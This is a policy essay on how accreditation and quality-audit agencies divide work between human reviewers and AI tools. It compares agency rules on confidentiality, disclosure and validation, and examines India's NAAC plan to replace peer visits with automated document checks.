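# Human responsibility for accreditation and quality-audit decisions made with AI assistance

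## How accreditation decisions are made and where AI enters

Accreditation is a formal decision that a university, a college or a single study programme meets a set of published standards. A quality audit is an external review of whether an institution has working procedures for assuring its own quality. Specialised agencies organise both and appoint panels of outside reviewers, usually academics, students and practitioners, who examine the evidence and propose findings. A commission, council or committee then makes the decision.

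Some agencies have started to try AI on parts of this work, from transcribing interviews to proposing ratings. IMINQA's survey *Digitalisation of External Quality Assurance Procedures and Practices in quality assurance agencies* (2025) drew 32 responses from 26 countries of the European Higher Education Area. It found only limited adoption of AI for data analysis and decision-making, though use may well have grown since. Whether people should stay responsible for the resulting judgements depends a good deal on what they do in a review now.

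### One review from start to finish

In 2024 Nakhon Si Thammarat Rajabhat University, in Thailand, went through a joint accreditation by agencies from Thailand, Japan and Taiwan. Kittiya Evans and Nualsupak Phunsap of the Thai agency describe the process in *University Evaluation Review*, a journal of the Japan University Accreditation Association (JUAA).

The three agencies first set the standards. They already shared six, divided into 24 indicators, and added a seventh on preserving arts and culture because Thailand's national standards contain one. The university then spent about three months writing its self-evaluation report on a template from the agencies' manual, with hyperlinks to supporting evidence in English. Six reviewers, two from each country, read the report and the evidence and met the day before the site visit.

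The one-day visit took place on 11 July. The reviewers interviewed managers, teaching staff, support staff and students, and looked at laboratories, a dormitory and a research centre. That evening they took a considerable time to agree on a quality level for each indicator. Afterwards the university suggested that two days would be better. The Thai reviewers and agency staff wanted a written rubric to make the scheme less subjective, since the reviewers came from three countries and had different backgrounds. Human panels are not a fixed standard against which to measure an AI system.

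The panel took six weeks to finish the report of its findings and sent it to the university, which agreed with the text and asked only for a change to a chart. A separate body, the scheme's joint committee, made the decision. On 31 October it approved the results and granted six years of accreditation.

European agencies work in much the same order. BFUG (2026), the group that prepares the work of education ministers in the European Higher Education Area, discussed a draft of revised common standards in March 2026. According to EQAR's *Standards and Guidelines for Quality Assurance in the European Higher Education Area*, the revision is due to end in late 2026 and ministers are due to adopt the standards in 2027, so the wording may still change. Under the draft, an external review should include a self-assessment, an assessment by independent peers that normally involves an in-person visit,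 a report and a follow-up. At least one reviewer must be a student.

The draft gives the institution two later chances to object. Before the panel finalises its report, the institution may check it for factual errors, such as a wrong enrolment figure or a policy that the panel overlooked. After the decision, the institution may appeal, but it must show that the outcome lacks sound evidence or that the agency applied its criteria incorrectly. The body that hears the appeal must be part of the agency but separate from the one that made the decision.

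Under the draft, agencies should also base outcomes on evidence documented in the panel's report. If the decision body relies on any other document, the agency should publish it with the decision. By the same logic, the agency would have to publish any AI analysis that went to the decision body without being included in the panel's report.

The details vary by agency. INQAAHE, the international network of quality assurance agencies, reviews its members much as they review colleges. For its *International Standards and Guidelines Review* (2026) of the Ontario College Quality Assurance Service (OCQAS), which reviews Ontario's public colleges, three reviewers held all their interviews on Zoom over three days in May. A Recognition Committee went through the draft before OCQAS checked it for factual errors, and INQAAHE's board had the final decision.

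Published rules are less clear about who signs. OCQAS's *Program Quality Assurance Process Audit* (2006), a report on St. Clair College, has signature lines for the college, the review panel and the agency's management board. Each signature meant that the signatory accepted the report's content. The document is twenty years old and may not match the agency's current practice, but it shows that three parties with different roles can be asked to sign the same report.

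The consequences of a refusal depend on the legal setting. Since 2019, Thai universities have been free to choose whether and how to undergo external assessment, so a refusal would probably have harmed Nakhon Si Thammarat Rajabhat University's reputation and partnerships more than anything else. The university later signed a dual-degree agreement with Chengdu University. In Ontario, according to INQAAHE, a ministerial directive makes validation by OCQAS a condition of provincial approval and funding eligibility for college programmes, so a new programme that fails validation can get neither.

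### Accreditation and audit, minimum and improvement

OCQAS runs two services that illustrate the difference between accreditation and audit fairly well. Its validation service checks each new programme against the provincial qualifications framework. This comes close to accreditation because it applies one set of requirements to one programme, and the result has direct consequences. Its audit examines the college as a whole and the college's own processes for reviewing programmes, collecting data and maintaining policies. OCQAS audits all 24 public colleges every five years, according to Confederation College's *Institution Quality Assurance*.

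Reviews also differ in purpose. In a threshold review the panel determines whether the institution meets a minimum, while in an improvement review it tries to help the institution do better, and its recommendations matter more than the verdict. Akinori Matsuzaka, writing in the same JUAA issue, points out that the two call for different procedures, and that any division of labour between AI and evaluators has to take the purpose into account. His own agency judges each university against that university's mission, so the same drop-out rate could be judged differently at a selective research university and at a college that admits adults without school certificates.

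In practice, reviews mix the thresholds associated with accreditation and the improvement associated with audit. Karen Belfer and colleagues, also in the JUAA issue, describe the purpose of the Ontario audit as developmental, but its panels rate every requirement as met, partially met or not met. Under the BFUG draft, all external reviews should serve both accountability and improvement.

The purpose of a review matters when delegating work to AI because it changes the consequences of an error. In a threshold review, wrongly rating a standard as "met" can let a weak programme enrol students, and wrongly rating it as "not met" can block a sound one. In an improvement review, a wrong rating does less immediate harm, and the more likely problem is a bland recommendation or a misdirected one that leads a college to change something that was working. A tool that classifies documents accurately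 could do well in a threshold review and still be of little use in an improvement review.

### AI along the sequence

AI can enter the process before the panel sees anything. INQAAHE records that OCQAS used a customised AI tool to prepare the self-evaluation for its own 2026 review. The tool drafted narrative sections from public information and generated questions about gaps. The executive director and the quality assurance manager revised and expanded the draft, and an external consultant and an independent reviewer read it before the final version. A panel may therefore be reading AI-drafted text even if its own agency doesn't use AI.

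If the reviewers and the institution do not share a language, the next step is translation. Shu-Yuan Wu and Jan Fell of the Taiwanese agency report in the JUAA issue that translating policies, reports and evidence for an international review was slow and costly, and that nuance was hard to preserve. Machine translation can cut the time and cost, but someone who knows both languages still has to check that the nuance is preserved.

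Reading the evidence takes the most work. In the Ontario trial, in which an AI system audited one college alongside a human panel, the evidence consisted of roughly 400 documents, spreadsheets, presentations and sets of minutes. At this stage, AI can summarise documents, match passages to the relevant requirement, and flag missing evidence or possible risks. During the site visit, it can transcribe and condense interviews. Afterwards, it can propose a rating for each requirement and draft the report. Matsuzaka adds two uses outside this sequence: a chatbot that reviewers can question to test their own thinking, and tailored training cases for new reviewers.

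Agencies have so far concentrated their AI work on the stages before the decision. *Exploring GenAI and machine learning in external quality assurance*, from ENQA, the European association of quality assurance agencies, describes two generative AI pilots at Quality and Qualifications Ireland, one of them in support of evaluation processes.

The usual term, "AI-assisted accreditation", covers very different uses of AI. Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *AI-Assisted Accreditation* (2026), a glossary entry, includes evidence review, the identification of compliance issues and the automation of some reporting, and adds that AI-assisted accreditation does not replace human peer review. Whether that is true in a given review depends on whether reviewers use the output, such as a list of compliance issues, as a reading aid or adopt it as their finding.

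### Four degrees of delegation

OCQAS's *CQAAP Standards 2015* (2015), an earlier version of the Ontario audit standards, requires a college to publish its academic policies, communicate them and apply them consistently across all programmes (requirement 5.6). Suppose a college has a grade appeals policy on its website, and course outlines in every programme except nursing link to it. In a group interview, two nursing students say they did not know a grade could be appealed.

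The lowest degree of AI assistance is clerical help. The system finds, sorts, translates or transcribes material and offers no opinion on whether the college meets the requirement. The reviewer receives the policy, the course outlines and the interview transcript in one folder, reads them, notices what they show about nursing and decides what it means. The main danger is that the system omits a document, because reviewers seldom look for one they do not know exists. In the JUAA issue, Punyisa Phumiphol of the Thai agency describes testing an extraction tool of this type on school reports. Of 240 extracted rows, 236 closely matched text that people had annotated by hand, but the tool's output matched only about 81% of the identifiers in the annotated set. The tool was for schools rather than universities, and the paper does not explain the gap between the two figures. Still, a reviewer who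 heard only the first figure would overestimate how complete the folder was.

The second degree is advice. The system points out that the nursing outlines lack the link, suggests a question for the students, or proposes "partially met" and gives reasons. The reviewer must still form a rating and justify it, but she now has to test the system's claims as well as read the evidence, and consider what those claims leave out. If the system flags the outlines but not the students' remark, she may spend the interview time on web links and never find out whether nursing students can use the appeal procedure.

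In a parallel rating, the third degree, the system and the panel rate the same requirement separately, and neither rating influences the other until both are recorded. The Ontario trial used this design. For requirement 5.6, the reviewer does everything she would have done without AI and then explains any disagreement. For example, the system might rate the requirement "met" because the policy is public and nearly every outline links to it, while the panel rates it "partially met" because of the interview. The agency needs a rule that says whose rating counts and who must record the reason. A parallel rating does not reduce the work of rating. It is useful because the two ratings can be compared, and the comparison is less useful if the reviewer has already seen the system's answer.

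At the fourth degree, the AI system's rating stands unless someone objects. The system rates every requirement, entering "met" for requirement 5.6, and the panel has until a set date to challenge any rating. The reviewer now decides whether to open the file rather than whether the college communicates its policies. If she has no reason to suspect a problem in nursing, she probably won't open it, and the rating becomes the finding. A common-sense variant sends every proposed shortfall to a human reviewer and lets each "met" through. The "met" ratings are still handled at the fourth degree, and they include any shortfall the system missed.

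A quick way to tell the degrees apart is to ask what happens if the reviewer does nothing. With clerical help or advice, there is no rating, and with a parallel rating, there is one on file but it has no effect. A standing rating becomes the college's result. The first three degrees therefore count as assistance, because a person forms the judgement, while the fourth counts as replacement for every finding that nobody opens.

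The same software can be involved to different degrees. A program gives clerical help if it only writes up findings the panel has settled, and advice if it also selects the findings. Summaries are hard to classify because one that leaves out the nursing students' remark has already shaped the rating, whatever the agency calls it. If reviewers always accept the program's advice, it works in practice like a standing rating, even if the procedure says that the panel decides.

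### Who does the work, who can correct it, who answers for it

Discussions of AI in accreditation often fail to separate the question of who does the work, meaning who reads, compares, rates and writes, from the question of who can correct it. From here on, human oversight means a person's ability and duty to understand, check, correct or reject what an AI system produces. Oversight requires both the ability and the duty, since a reviewer who must check the output but has no access to the transcripts cannot oversee it meaningfully.

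The third question is who answers for the result. People often use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably here. Responsibility is the duty, attached to a role, to see that a task or decision is done properly. Accountability is the duty to explain the decision to those entitled to ask, and to bear consequences if it was wrong. Responsibility applies during the review, while accountability usually begins once somebody complains.

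These roles were already separate before AI. In the Thai case, six reviewers did the evaluation, the university could object to the report, and the joint committee approved the outcome. Under the BFUG draft, reviewers act in a personal capacity, and the agency remains responsible for final outcomes and for the quality of any activity a partner carries out for it. On a natural reading, the agency keeps that responsibility when it also uses an AI system, though the draft does not address this directly. It requires human oversight where institutions use AI in learning, teaching and assessment, but its standards for external reviews and for agencies do not mention AI.

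An agency can therefore remain as responsible for its decisions as before while becoming less able to correct them. Suppose the invented college appeals against a "partially met" on requirement 5.6. If the panel had only clerical help, its chair can tell the appeal body which students said what and why the panel gave it weight. If an AI system produced the rating and it stood because nobody objected, the chair may have signed the same report without opening the nursing transcript, and the agency has nobody who weighed the evidence at the time.

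This is also why common reassurances establish less than they appear to. "The AI only did the drafting" describes how the work was divided. "A human reviews every output" describes how errors might be corrected, but not how much time and evidence the reviewer gets. "The agency remains fully responsible" identifies whom a college can complain to, but it would be true whether the agency's staff had checked every rating or none.

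## Rules that bar AI or allow it only as an assistant

Most agencies that have published rules on AI want people to make the final judgement, but they disagree about how reviewers may use AI before then. Some try to keep a college's documents out of AI tools altogether, while others let reviewers search, summarise or draft with AI as long as the panel decides what the evidence means.

### The case for keeping documents out

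The Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges (SACSCOC), which accredits universities mainly in the southern United States, has one of the strictest rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Accreditation*, a guideline its board endorsed in December 2024, forbids evaluators to upload, copy or distribute an institution's materials by any electronic means, including AI tools, that would give people outside the review access to them. Review committees should not use AI agents in their deliberations or send AI assistants to summarise meetings. Staff should keep institutional materials out of external AI tools until the commission has its own secure platform.

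The main reason for these rules is confidentiality. Reports to the commission may contain financial details or strategic plans that the institution does not mean to publish. An outside platform may have weak security, or its operator may train future models on what users upload. In rare cases, a model trained on a report may reproduce its text word for word for another user.

The case for a flat ban is stronger than this list of risks suggests. A college has to hand over documents to be accredited, and it doesn't choose the software its reviewers use. Those reviewers work at other institutions, often with their own computers and accounts, which no agency can inspect. A flat ban is crude, but a reviewer can follow it without studying a company's data policy. If colleges expected their documents to end up in commercial systems, they would probably send less candid ones, and the panel would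 learn less.

SACSCOC does let institutions use AI to prepare their own reports. This is consistent with its stricter treatment of reviewers, because a reviewer who uploads a college's budget puts the college's information at risk without asking, a risk the college can choose to take for itself.

The other reason is the integrity of the review. Accreditation relies on the expertise, judgement and discretion of peers, and SACSCOC believes their use of AI could lower the quality of the review and lead to flawed outcomes. The guideline does not explain how, but the rule on meeting summaries suggests one plausible explanation. Panel members try out harsh readings in private and later withdraw them. They may stop voicing such readings if software is taking notes, and a summary can give a passing remark the same weight as a settled view.

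The European Research Council, which funds academic research, puts more weight on this second reason. Its guidelines for grant reviewers, announced in March (ERC, 2026), are based on confidentiality and "non-delegation of the evaluation task". Reviewers may not use AI to summarise a proposal, assess its merit or draft an evaluation. Grant review compares proposals rather than examining a working institution, so the parallel is loose. But unlike a confidentiality rule, a non-delegation rule would forbid AI summaries even on a perfectly secure computer.

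### Whether the ban still stands

The SACSCOC guideline appears to be in force. SACSCOC changed its name to The Commission on Colleges and Universities in June 2026, and its document list still included the guideline, dated December 2024, in September. Its *Recent Changes* log, which runs to July 2026, lists no revision to the guideline. SACSCOC's *Good Practices in the Use of Generative AI* (2025) is newer but is written for member institutions, not evaluators.

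It is less clear how binding the ban is. The word "prohibited" appears in a guideline, which the Commission on Colleges and Universities defines as an advisory statement that helps institutions meet requirements, whereas it defines a policy as a required course of action. The AI guideline contains no penalty of its own, but evaluators may have firmer duties under the commission's separate policy on their ethical obligations.

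### What is left once the tool is secure

The confidentiality argument depends on where the documents go. An agency can run a model on its own servers, or pay for a service that neither trains on uploads nor shows them to outsiders. SACSCOC tells institutions to use only platforms of that kind. Read literally, its ban for evaluators may not apply to such a tool, because the ban covers means that would expose documents to unauthorised people. The restriction on staff ends once the commission provides a secure platform. Only the rule on deliberations has no such condition, so it is the most likely to remain as technology improves.

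A Californian accreditor, the WASC Senior College and University Commission (WSCUC), published a draft policy in the July issue of WSCUC's *Commission Policy Updates* (2024) that would have forbidden peer reviewers to put institutional content into AI tools. The version it approved in November bars only external tools that fail its security standards, according to the December issue of WSCUC's *Commission Policy Updates* (2024). WSCUC provides reviewers with approved tools to organise and summarise large amounts of written material, but reviewers may not use them to draw conclusions, carry out independent analysis or develop even an initial interpretation. In September 2026 the commission still listed WSCUC's *Artificial Intelligence in Accreditation Policy* among its policies.

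WSCUC dropped its ban once it had a tool it trusted, but it still limits what the tool may do. That limit is hard to follow because choosing what goes into a summary already involves some interpretation.

The Commission on Accreditation of Healthcare Management Education (CAHME, 2026) lets site visitors use three commercial chatbots, Duck.ai, ChatGPT and Claude, but only to polish their own prose. They may not upload, paste or summarise self-studies, exhibits or meeting notes, or enter any name that would identify a programme or a student. The policy lists the settings to switch off, including model training, memory and shared links. A visitor who cannot verify a required setting must not use the tool.

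CAHME's policy is the most detailed of these, but it contains a conflict. It allows visitors to use AI to improve the grammar and organisation of a site visit report. It also bars them from putting programme materials into AI tools, and it defines those materials to include anything derived from a site visit, including a draft of the report. A cautious visitor would probably paste in single sentences with the names removed, so the tool could do little to improve the report's organisation.

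Even a secure AI tool leaves some confidentiality risks. Transcribing an interview with software creates a searchable record of which student complained about which lecturer, and that record could leak from the agency's own files or surface in an appeal. The confidentiality argument for keeping AI out is therefore strongest for interviews and private deliberations, and weak for a policy the college has already put on its website.

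### The case for assistance, clause by clause

Agencies that permit AI assistance point to the amount of reading reviewers face. A reviewer with a full-time job elsewhere cannot study every document closely, and missing a passage can harm a college just as a machine's misreading can. If software finds the relevant passages, she has more time for the interview, where a person is hardest to replace. AI can also help reviewers who write in a second language state their findings more exactly. These agencies see little risk in assistance because the panel can reject whatever the software offers.

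ENQA encourages this approach in its non-binding *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in External QA*, which resulted from a consultation with its members in 2025. ENQA says the topics include transparency, data protection, fitness for purpose, human oversight and staff training. When it reviews agencies, it will not assess whether they follow the guidelines. In December 2025, however, ENQA added a policy on AI for agencies, reviewers and coordinators to the rules for its agency reviews. All review documents have had to comply with the updated rules since 1 April 2026.

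National and specialised agencies have written texts of their own, and the number is growing. NAAB (2026), which accredits architecture degrees in the United States, put an appendix on AI into effect in August. Five others show how far the permissive position stretches:

- HAHE (2026), the Hellenic Authority for Higher Education, adopted a policy in July with separate rules for institutions, panels, staff and the council that decides.
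- ABET, which accredits engineering and computing programmes, has a short statement with no date.
- ACCET's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2025) come from an American accreditor of continuing education and training.
- NECHE's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Accreditation Process* is a proposal by the New England Commission of Higher Education. Under NECHE's *August 2026 Policy Revisions* (2026), comments were due by 11 September and the commission planned to decide at its meeting that month. The published text still has the word "DATE" where the date of adoption belongs, so it is safest to treat it as a draft.
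- FIBAA (2026), an agency based in Germany that specialises in business programmes, drew on ENQA's guidelines for its policy of July.

| Agency | What reviewers may do with AI | Must reviewers disclose it? | Confidential material | Who validates the output | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACSCOC | No task named | No rule | No upload that exposes it outside the review | No rule | None named |
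| CAHME | Edit their own wording | Only suspected violations | Keep out of all AI tools | Each site visitor | Training, suspension or removal |
| HAHE | Review documents, draft, refine language | Yes, with tool and tasks | Only with "explicit safeguards" | The panel | May affect the validity of the outcome |
| NECHE (proposed) | "Support" peer review | No rule for reviewers | Only in systems the commission licenses | Nobody named | None named |
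| ABET | No task named | No rule for reviewers | General confidentiality policies apply | Nobody named | None named |
| ACCET | Assist in analysis | No rule for reviewers | General data protection rules apply | Qualified staff or evaluators | None named |
| FIBAA | Support the assessment of evidence, prepare deliberations, draft reports | Yes, if the effect is substantive | Only in approved, secure environments | Qualified experts | Corrective measures, no penalty named |

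A reviewer of the invented college from requirement 5.6 might want AI to list the programmes whose outlines lack a link to the grade appeals policy. HAHE would allow this as document review, with safeguards for anything confidential, and NECHE would allow it on licensed software. CAHME would not, because its site visitors may not use AI to map evidence to standards or identify gaps.

A panel member might want AI to summarize the student interviews. HAHE tells panel members not to use AI for confidential interview notes. FIBAA has no such exclusion and would accept the summary if she made it in an approved environment and the agency documented it. ACCET would accept it once a qualified person had validated it.

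Finally, she asks for a proposed rating. HAHE forbids this because AI must not generate the panel's judgements on standards. ACCET seems to expect it, because its list of outputs that people must validate includes AI-generated recommendations. FIBAA allows AI to support the "interpretation of compliance with standards" but not to determine evaluation outcomes or produce peer review conclusions. It is unclear whether that would allow a proposed rating that the panel accepts after only brief consideration.

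HAHE tries to close this gap for its council, whose members may use AI to find evidence in the panel's report but not to reach conclusions about compliance "directly or indirectly". If the council enforced "indirectly" as written, members could hardly use the search that the same paragraph permits. A member who searches the report for the word "appeals" and gets no result has already learned something about compliance from the tool.

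Institutions face stricter disclosure rules than reviewers do. NECHE expects a college to describe its use of AI in the introduction to its report, and ABET wants programmes to acknowledge theirs, but neither requires the same of its own reviewers. A college could therefore receive a finding drafted by AI without knowing it. HAHE requires both institutions and reviewers to disclose their use of AI. It also forbids institutions to simulate stakeholder input with AI, which matters to panels because invented student comments would be hard to detect in written evidence.

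### What counts as judgement, and what counts as checking

Of these agencies, only ABET defines human judgement, as "the deliberate exercise of reasoning and decision-making by individuals", informed by knowledge, experience, awareness of context, ethical considerations and personal accountability. This definition could matter in practice, because a reviewer who accepts a proposed rating without opening the evidence has made a decision without reasoning deliberately, so by this standard AI has replaced her judgement.

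ABET bars AI from replacing people "in any aspect" of the evaluation, but it does not say how anyone would find out if this had happened, and it provides no checklist, record or sanction. It promises to check its administrative software for accuracy and bias before use and to monitor it afterwards. It sets no comparable requirement for tools that reviewers might use in the evaluation itself, where a mistake would usually do more damage.

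The others use "human judgement", or a similar phrase, without defining it. ACCET requires qualified staff or evaluators to review and validate AI output before it enters a determination, but does not specify what they should compare it with. Because staff may validate the output, a finding could in principle meet this requirement before any peer reviewer had looked at the evidence. NECHE has only a general rule that AI may support peer analysis but not replace it.

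FIBAA comes closest to having a procedure. When AI has had a substantive effect on a work product or a review, the responsible staff member fills in a form recording the tool, its purpose and how the output contributed. The staff member also ticks boxes to confirm that someone critically reviewed the output and corrected it "if necessary", and that a human made the final decisions, then signs the form. A manager may countersign. The form gives an appeal body a name and a date, which is more than most agencies offer. But it doesn't show whether the review took five minutes or five hours, and the staff member who signs may not be the expert who checked the output.

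HAHE's disclosure statement has a similar weakness. The user fills in the tool, the tasks and the people who verified the content, but the rest is prewritten, including the assurance that AI did not replace human oversight at any stage. A panel that checked nothing would therefore submit the same assurance as a careful one. Disclosure can still be useful when it is specific. For example, a footnote in the Greek policy credits its definition of artificial intelligence to ChatGPT, so readers can judge the definition knowing where it came from.

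CAHME gives the clearest instructions. Before submitting a report, a site visitor must make sure that the edited text keeps her original meaning, reflects her own observations and conclusions, and contains no new inaccuracy or bias. She can do this because she wrote the original and can compare the two versions. The policy also forbids edits that change the severity of a judgement, such as replacing "students did not know" with "awareness could be improved".

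Checking a summary of the evidence is much harder, because the reviewer would have to compare it with documents that she used the tool to avoid reading. The permissive policies therefore call for verification where it takes the most work, and they give the least detail about how to do it. An agency could be more specific by requiring reviewers to open the source behind every finding, read a random sample of the documents that the software did not flag, or write down their own rating before seeing the proposed one. None of the policies compared here requires any of these steps. Whether human reviewers catch AI mistakes at all is an empirical question.

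### Why people should reach the final judgement

The policies mostly assert that human judgement must remain, while Matsuzaka, of JUAA, tries to show why. He begins with a substantial concession, citing Sarah Mason's 2023 argument that AI is likely to take over the evaluator competencies on the American Evaluation Association's 2018 list that are not social, creative or strategic. These competencies include the systematic use of evidence and the choice of evaluation questions, which many reviewers would consider the core of their work.

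In his account, some work remains for people because the validity of evidence depends heavily on its context, which includes more than text. Some of that context comes out only in conversation, through things that people imply or leave unsaid, so agencies visit institutions as well as reading about them. At the invented college, the two nursing students might glance at each other before one says she "supposes" there is a form somewhere. A transcript would record only her words, but a reviewer in the room would also see the glance and could ask another question.

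Matsuzaka then argues that the final judgement has to consider the whole institution. Japanese universities are collecting far more data on their students, so panels will receive more evidence and more isolated findings. He cites Bjørn Stensaker and Theodor Leiber, who pointed out in 2015 that large universities contain many competing interests and have trouble agreeing on priorities. A review that delivers unconnected findings can deepen those divisions, because each unit fixes its own item and nobody considers how quality works across the institution. For example, the nursing students' ignorance might have the same cause as a staffing problem found under another requirement, and a list of separate ratings would not show the connection.

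He accepts that AI can integrate information as well as list it, but claims that it "cannot fully interpret anything unsaid or nuanced". The rest of his argument depends on this claim. He acknowledges that he offers no data for it and leaves empirical work to the future. He also could not draw on his agency's experience, because the association had not yet used AI in evaluation when he wrote.

The argument combines two claims, and the first is much stronger. A reviewer in the room perceives things that never reach the file, however capable the software that reads the file becomes. This supports having people conduct the interviews and giving them a say in the rating. The second claim is that software cannot interpret subtle material even when given it, and only trials can settle that. If that claim is false, there is still good reason for people to talk to the nursing students, but less reason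 for people to check whether 60 course outlines contain a link.

The point about the whole institution also complicates the use of AI as an assistant. A reviewer who reads only the passages a tool selects may never form the overall view she is supposed to contribute. Matsuzaka recommends AI for data collection and analysis because it would free evaluators' time, but his argument works only if they spend some of that time reading beyond what the tool selects.

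Nasser Paydar, president of the Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA), an American association that recognises accreditors, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In a short essay, *Can Accreditation Stay Human in an AI-Driven Future?* (2025), he writes that "data are not decisions" and that machines cannot replace the deliberation that turns evidence into understanding, but he supports the second claim with no example or study. His more interesting point is that peer review is a dialogue among professionals, who interpret evidence in the light of an institution's mission. If that dialogue is valuable to the people in it, replacing it with a machine would lose something even if the ratings were identical. SACSCOC makes the related point that too much AI-written narrative in a self-evaluation can cut short the campus conversations that lead to improvement. This argument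 applies whatever AI can or can't do, but it matters most in an improvement review and fairly little in a threshold check, where students mainly need the verdict to be right.

The two pilots at Quality and Qualifications Ireland (QQI) offer modest support for AI as an assistant. ENQA describes one in which the agency used generative AI in a review under the European Approach, a shared procedure for programmes run jointly by universities in several countries. In the other, the agency combined Microsoft Copilot with manual work to identify themes across its reviews of independent and private colleges, and published the result. Marie Gould, who leads the agency's monitoring and review work, reports gains in efficiency and effectiveness but gives no figures. She also says the team found it hard to describe its method transparently in the published analysis, a problem that bears on every disclosure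 rule above. If the staff who designed the exercise struggled to explain who had done what, a volunteer reviewer filling in a template at the end of a site visit is unlikely to do better.

Using AI for thematic analysis is also easy to justify, because the reviews are over, no college's status depends on the output, and confidentiality is hardly a concern if the reports are public. HAHE permits AI for the same purpose, but only on reports it has finalised and published. An agency can infer little from success in thematic analysis about whether the same software should read evidence for a decision that is still open.

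Catalonia's agency, AQU Catalunya, tested AI on a task closer to the accreditation decision. According to the same ENQA article, it trained models on more than 1,400 past evaluations to flag degree programmes at risk of a poor accreditation outcome. The models did well for bachelor's programmes and much worse for master's programmes. Because the agency set them to err towards flagging, they also flagged some programmes that were doing well. Its team concluded that such tools can flag risks but cannot replace expert panels. The poor results for master's programmes support this conclusion for the pilot's models, which worked from numerical indicators, but are less relevant to software that can read the documents.

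### Use that nobody reports

A ban works only if reviewers obey it, and many already use AI. *Towards Responsible Use of AI in External Quality Assurance* (Dolgopolova, 2026) summarises for the Estonian agency HAKA a February 2026 survey in which 59 of 79 experts said they used AI at least rarely. A reviewer under a strict rule can still paste a college's self-study into a chatbot at home, and the agency would probably never know. She would be using whatever account she had, without approved settings and without telling her colleagues. The college's data would be at greater risk than if the agency had supplied a secure tool.

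How often this happens under a ban is unknown, and the objection is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. People occasionally break most rules, and many reviewers would respect a clear one. Still, the objection does show that a ban needs either a safe alternative or a way to detect breaches, and SACSCOC's guideline gives evaluators neither.

Unclear rules can lead to disputes like a recent one over European research funding. *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a company alleged its proposal was evaluated unfairly because outside experts had used third-party AI systems on it. The Ombudsman asked the European Commission and its funding agency what rules apply to evaluators and whether they must disclose their use of AI. The allegation is unproven, and the case concerns grants, not accreditation. But a college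 that suspected its panel of the same conduct would need answers to the same questions, and several of the policies above don't require anyone to put those answers in writing.

Sanctions for misusing AI can also discourage people from reporting misuse. CAHME asks site visitors to report suspected violations by themselves or their colleagues, and the penalties, from extra training to permanent removal, fall on the visitor. At HAHE, a breach may affect the validity of the accreditation outcome. This protects the public from an unsound decision, but a university that did nothing wrong can lose its result because of a reviewer's breach. A panel chair who discovers such a breach a week before the report is due has a strong reason to keep quiet. An agency that wants to hear about mistakes would do better to separate the reviewer's penalty from the university's result, and pay for new reviewers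 to repeat the affected part of the review.

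## The case for replacing peer visits with automated checks

The policies above disagree about what reviewers may do with AI, but all of them keep the reviewers. India's National Assessment and Accreditation Council (NAAC), the public body that accredits whole universities and colleges, plans to drop the visiting panel for its basic level of accreditation. In July 2025 its chairman, Anil Sahasrabudhe, told NDTV that a new system would replace peer visits with document checks and AI, starting in August. More than a year later NAAC had not launched it, so it has no results yet and the case for it rests on the faults of the old system.

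### What NAAC announced

Under the old system, NAAC assessed an institution on about 90 parameters. Documents supported 70% of them, according to Sahasrabudhe, and a peer team evaluated the other 30% during a visit. NAAC then graded the institution on an eight-point scale.

At the basic level, an institution either passes or does not. NAAC would score universities on 55 parameters, autonomous colleges on 50 and colleges affiliated to a university on 40. To pass, they would need 50%, 45% and 40% of the marks respectively. The committee behind the reform, led by the former space agency chief K. Radhakrishnan, had wanted a third result, "awaiting accreditation", for institutions just below the pass mark (Ministry of Education, *Transformative Reforms for Strengthening Assessment and Accreditation of Higher Education Institutions*, 2023). Without it, a college that misses by one mark gets the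 same label as one that misses by thirty. And if NAAC simply adds up the marks, a college could fail every parameter on student complaints and still pass because of its buildings and staff qualifications.

To check the documents, software would generate questions from the institution's claims and send them to about 100 people chosen at random from a large pool. Each institution would start with a credibility score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score would rise if respondents confirmed the documents and fall if they reported discrepancies. Sahasrabudhe did not say how this score would affect the marks. The marks can't simply be multiplied by the score, because a university with 90% of the marks would then start at 45% and fail.

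Free Press Journal's *New NAAC Accreditation System To Focus On AI-Driven Assessment & Online Verification* (2025) adds that machine learning would scan the institution's data and that AI would monitor the credibility of the respondents. People would still judge whether a claim is true, but by answering an AI-run questionnaire, probably without having read the whole file or met anyone at the college.

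There are five graded levels above the basic level, for which a university might have to satisfy 80 to 100 parameters. Visits resume at Levels 3, 4 and 5, partly online. The Radhakrishnan committee wanted expert peers in the graded assessments generally, so experts would probably assess Levels 1 and 2 remotely. The basic level therefore gets the least human attention, although a wrong pass there does students the most harm. But it is also the level where a single list of requirements can most easily apply to all institutions.

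### What has happened since

The August date followed earlier ones. On 27 January 2024, NAAC's executive committee resolved to change systems and meant to finish by that December, according to Gupta's opinion article *Challenge for Quality Assurance of HEIs* (2026). Careers360's *NAAC to roll out binary accreditation system from April-May 2025* gave the next date. In December 2025, NAAC wrote only that it "has proposed to launch" the basic level (*Public Notice*, 2025). Three days later, the government told parliament that NAAC was implementing the reform in two phases, but gave no date (Ministry of Education, *New Framework of National Assessment and Accreditation Council*, 2025).

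In July 2026 colleges were still waiting for the final manuals, metrics and procedures, according to The New Indian Express' *Varsities on tenterhooks over delay in enforcing NAAC reforms*. At NAAC's anniversary on 16 September, the chief guest wished it a year in which it could launch both levels, according to The New Indian Express' *32nd Foundation Day celebrations of National Assessment and Accreditation Council (NAAC)* (2026). Press reports about NAAC in November and December didn't mention a launch either.

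AI tools to flag suspicious data were also still in development, Sahasrabudhe said in an interview first published in August 2025, the month of the planned launch. *NAAC grades to be replaced by binary system* (Tiwari, 2025) also quotes him as saying that "we operate on trust" and intervene when somebody complains, without verifying each institution's data. He was describing a planned national database that several agencies would share, so this may be compatible with questioning 100 people about every applicant. But the two descriptions imply very different amounts of checking, and only a published procedure would show which applies.

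Sahasrabudhe did not say which person or committee would issue the decision or how a college could contest it. The Radhakrishnan committee had gone a little further, suggesting that an expert could give each item of data its final confidence grade after seeing the survey responses, and that a time-limited process could deal with grievances. NAAC may or may not keep either idea. If a total above the pass mark becomes the result and nobody has to open the file, automated checks will replace human judgment at the basic level rather than assist it.

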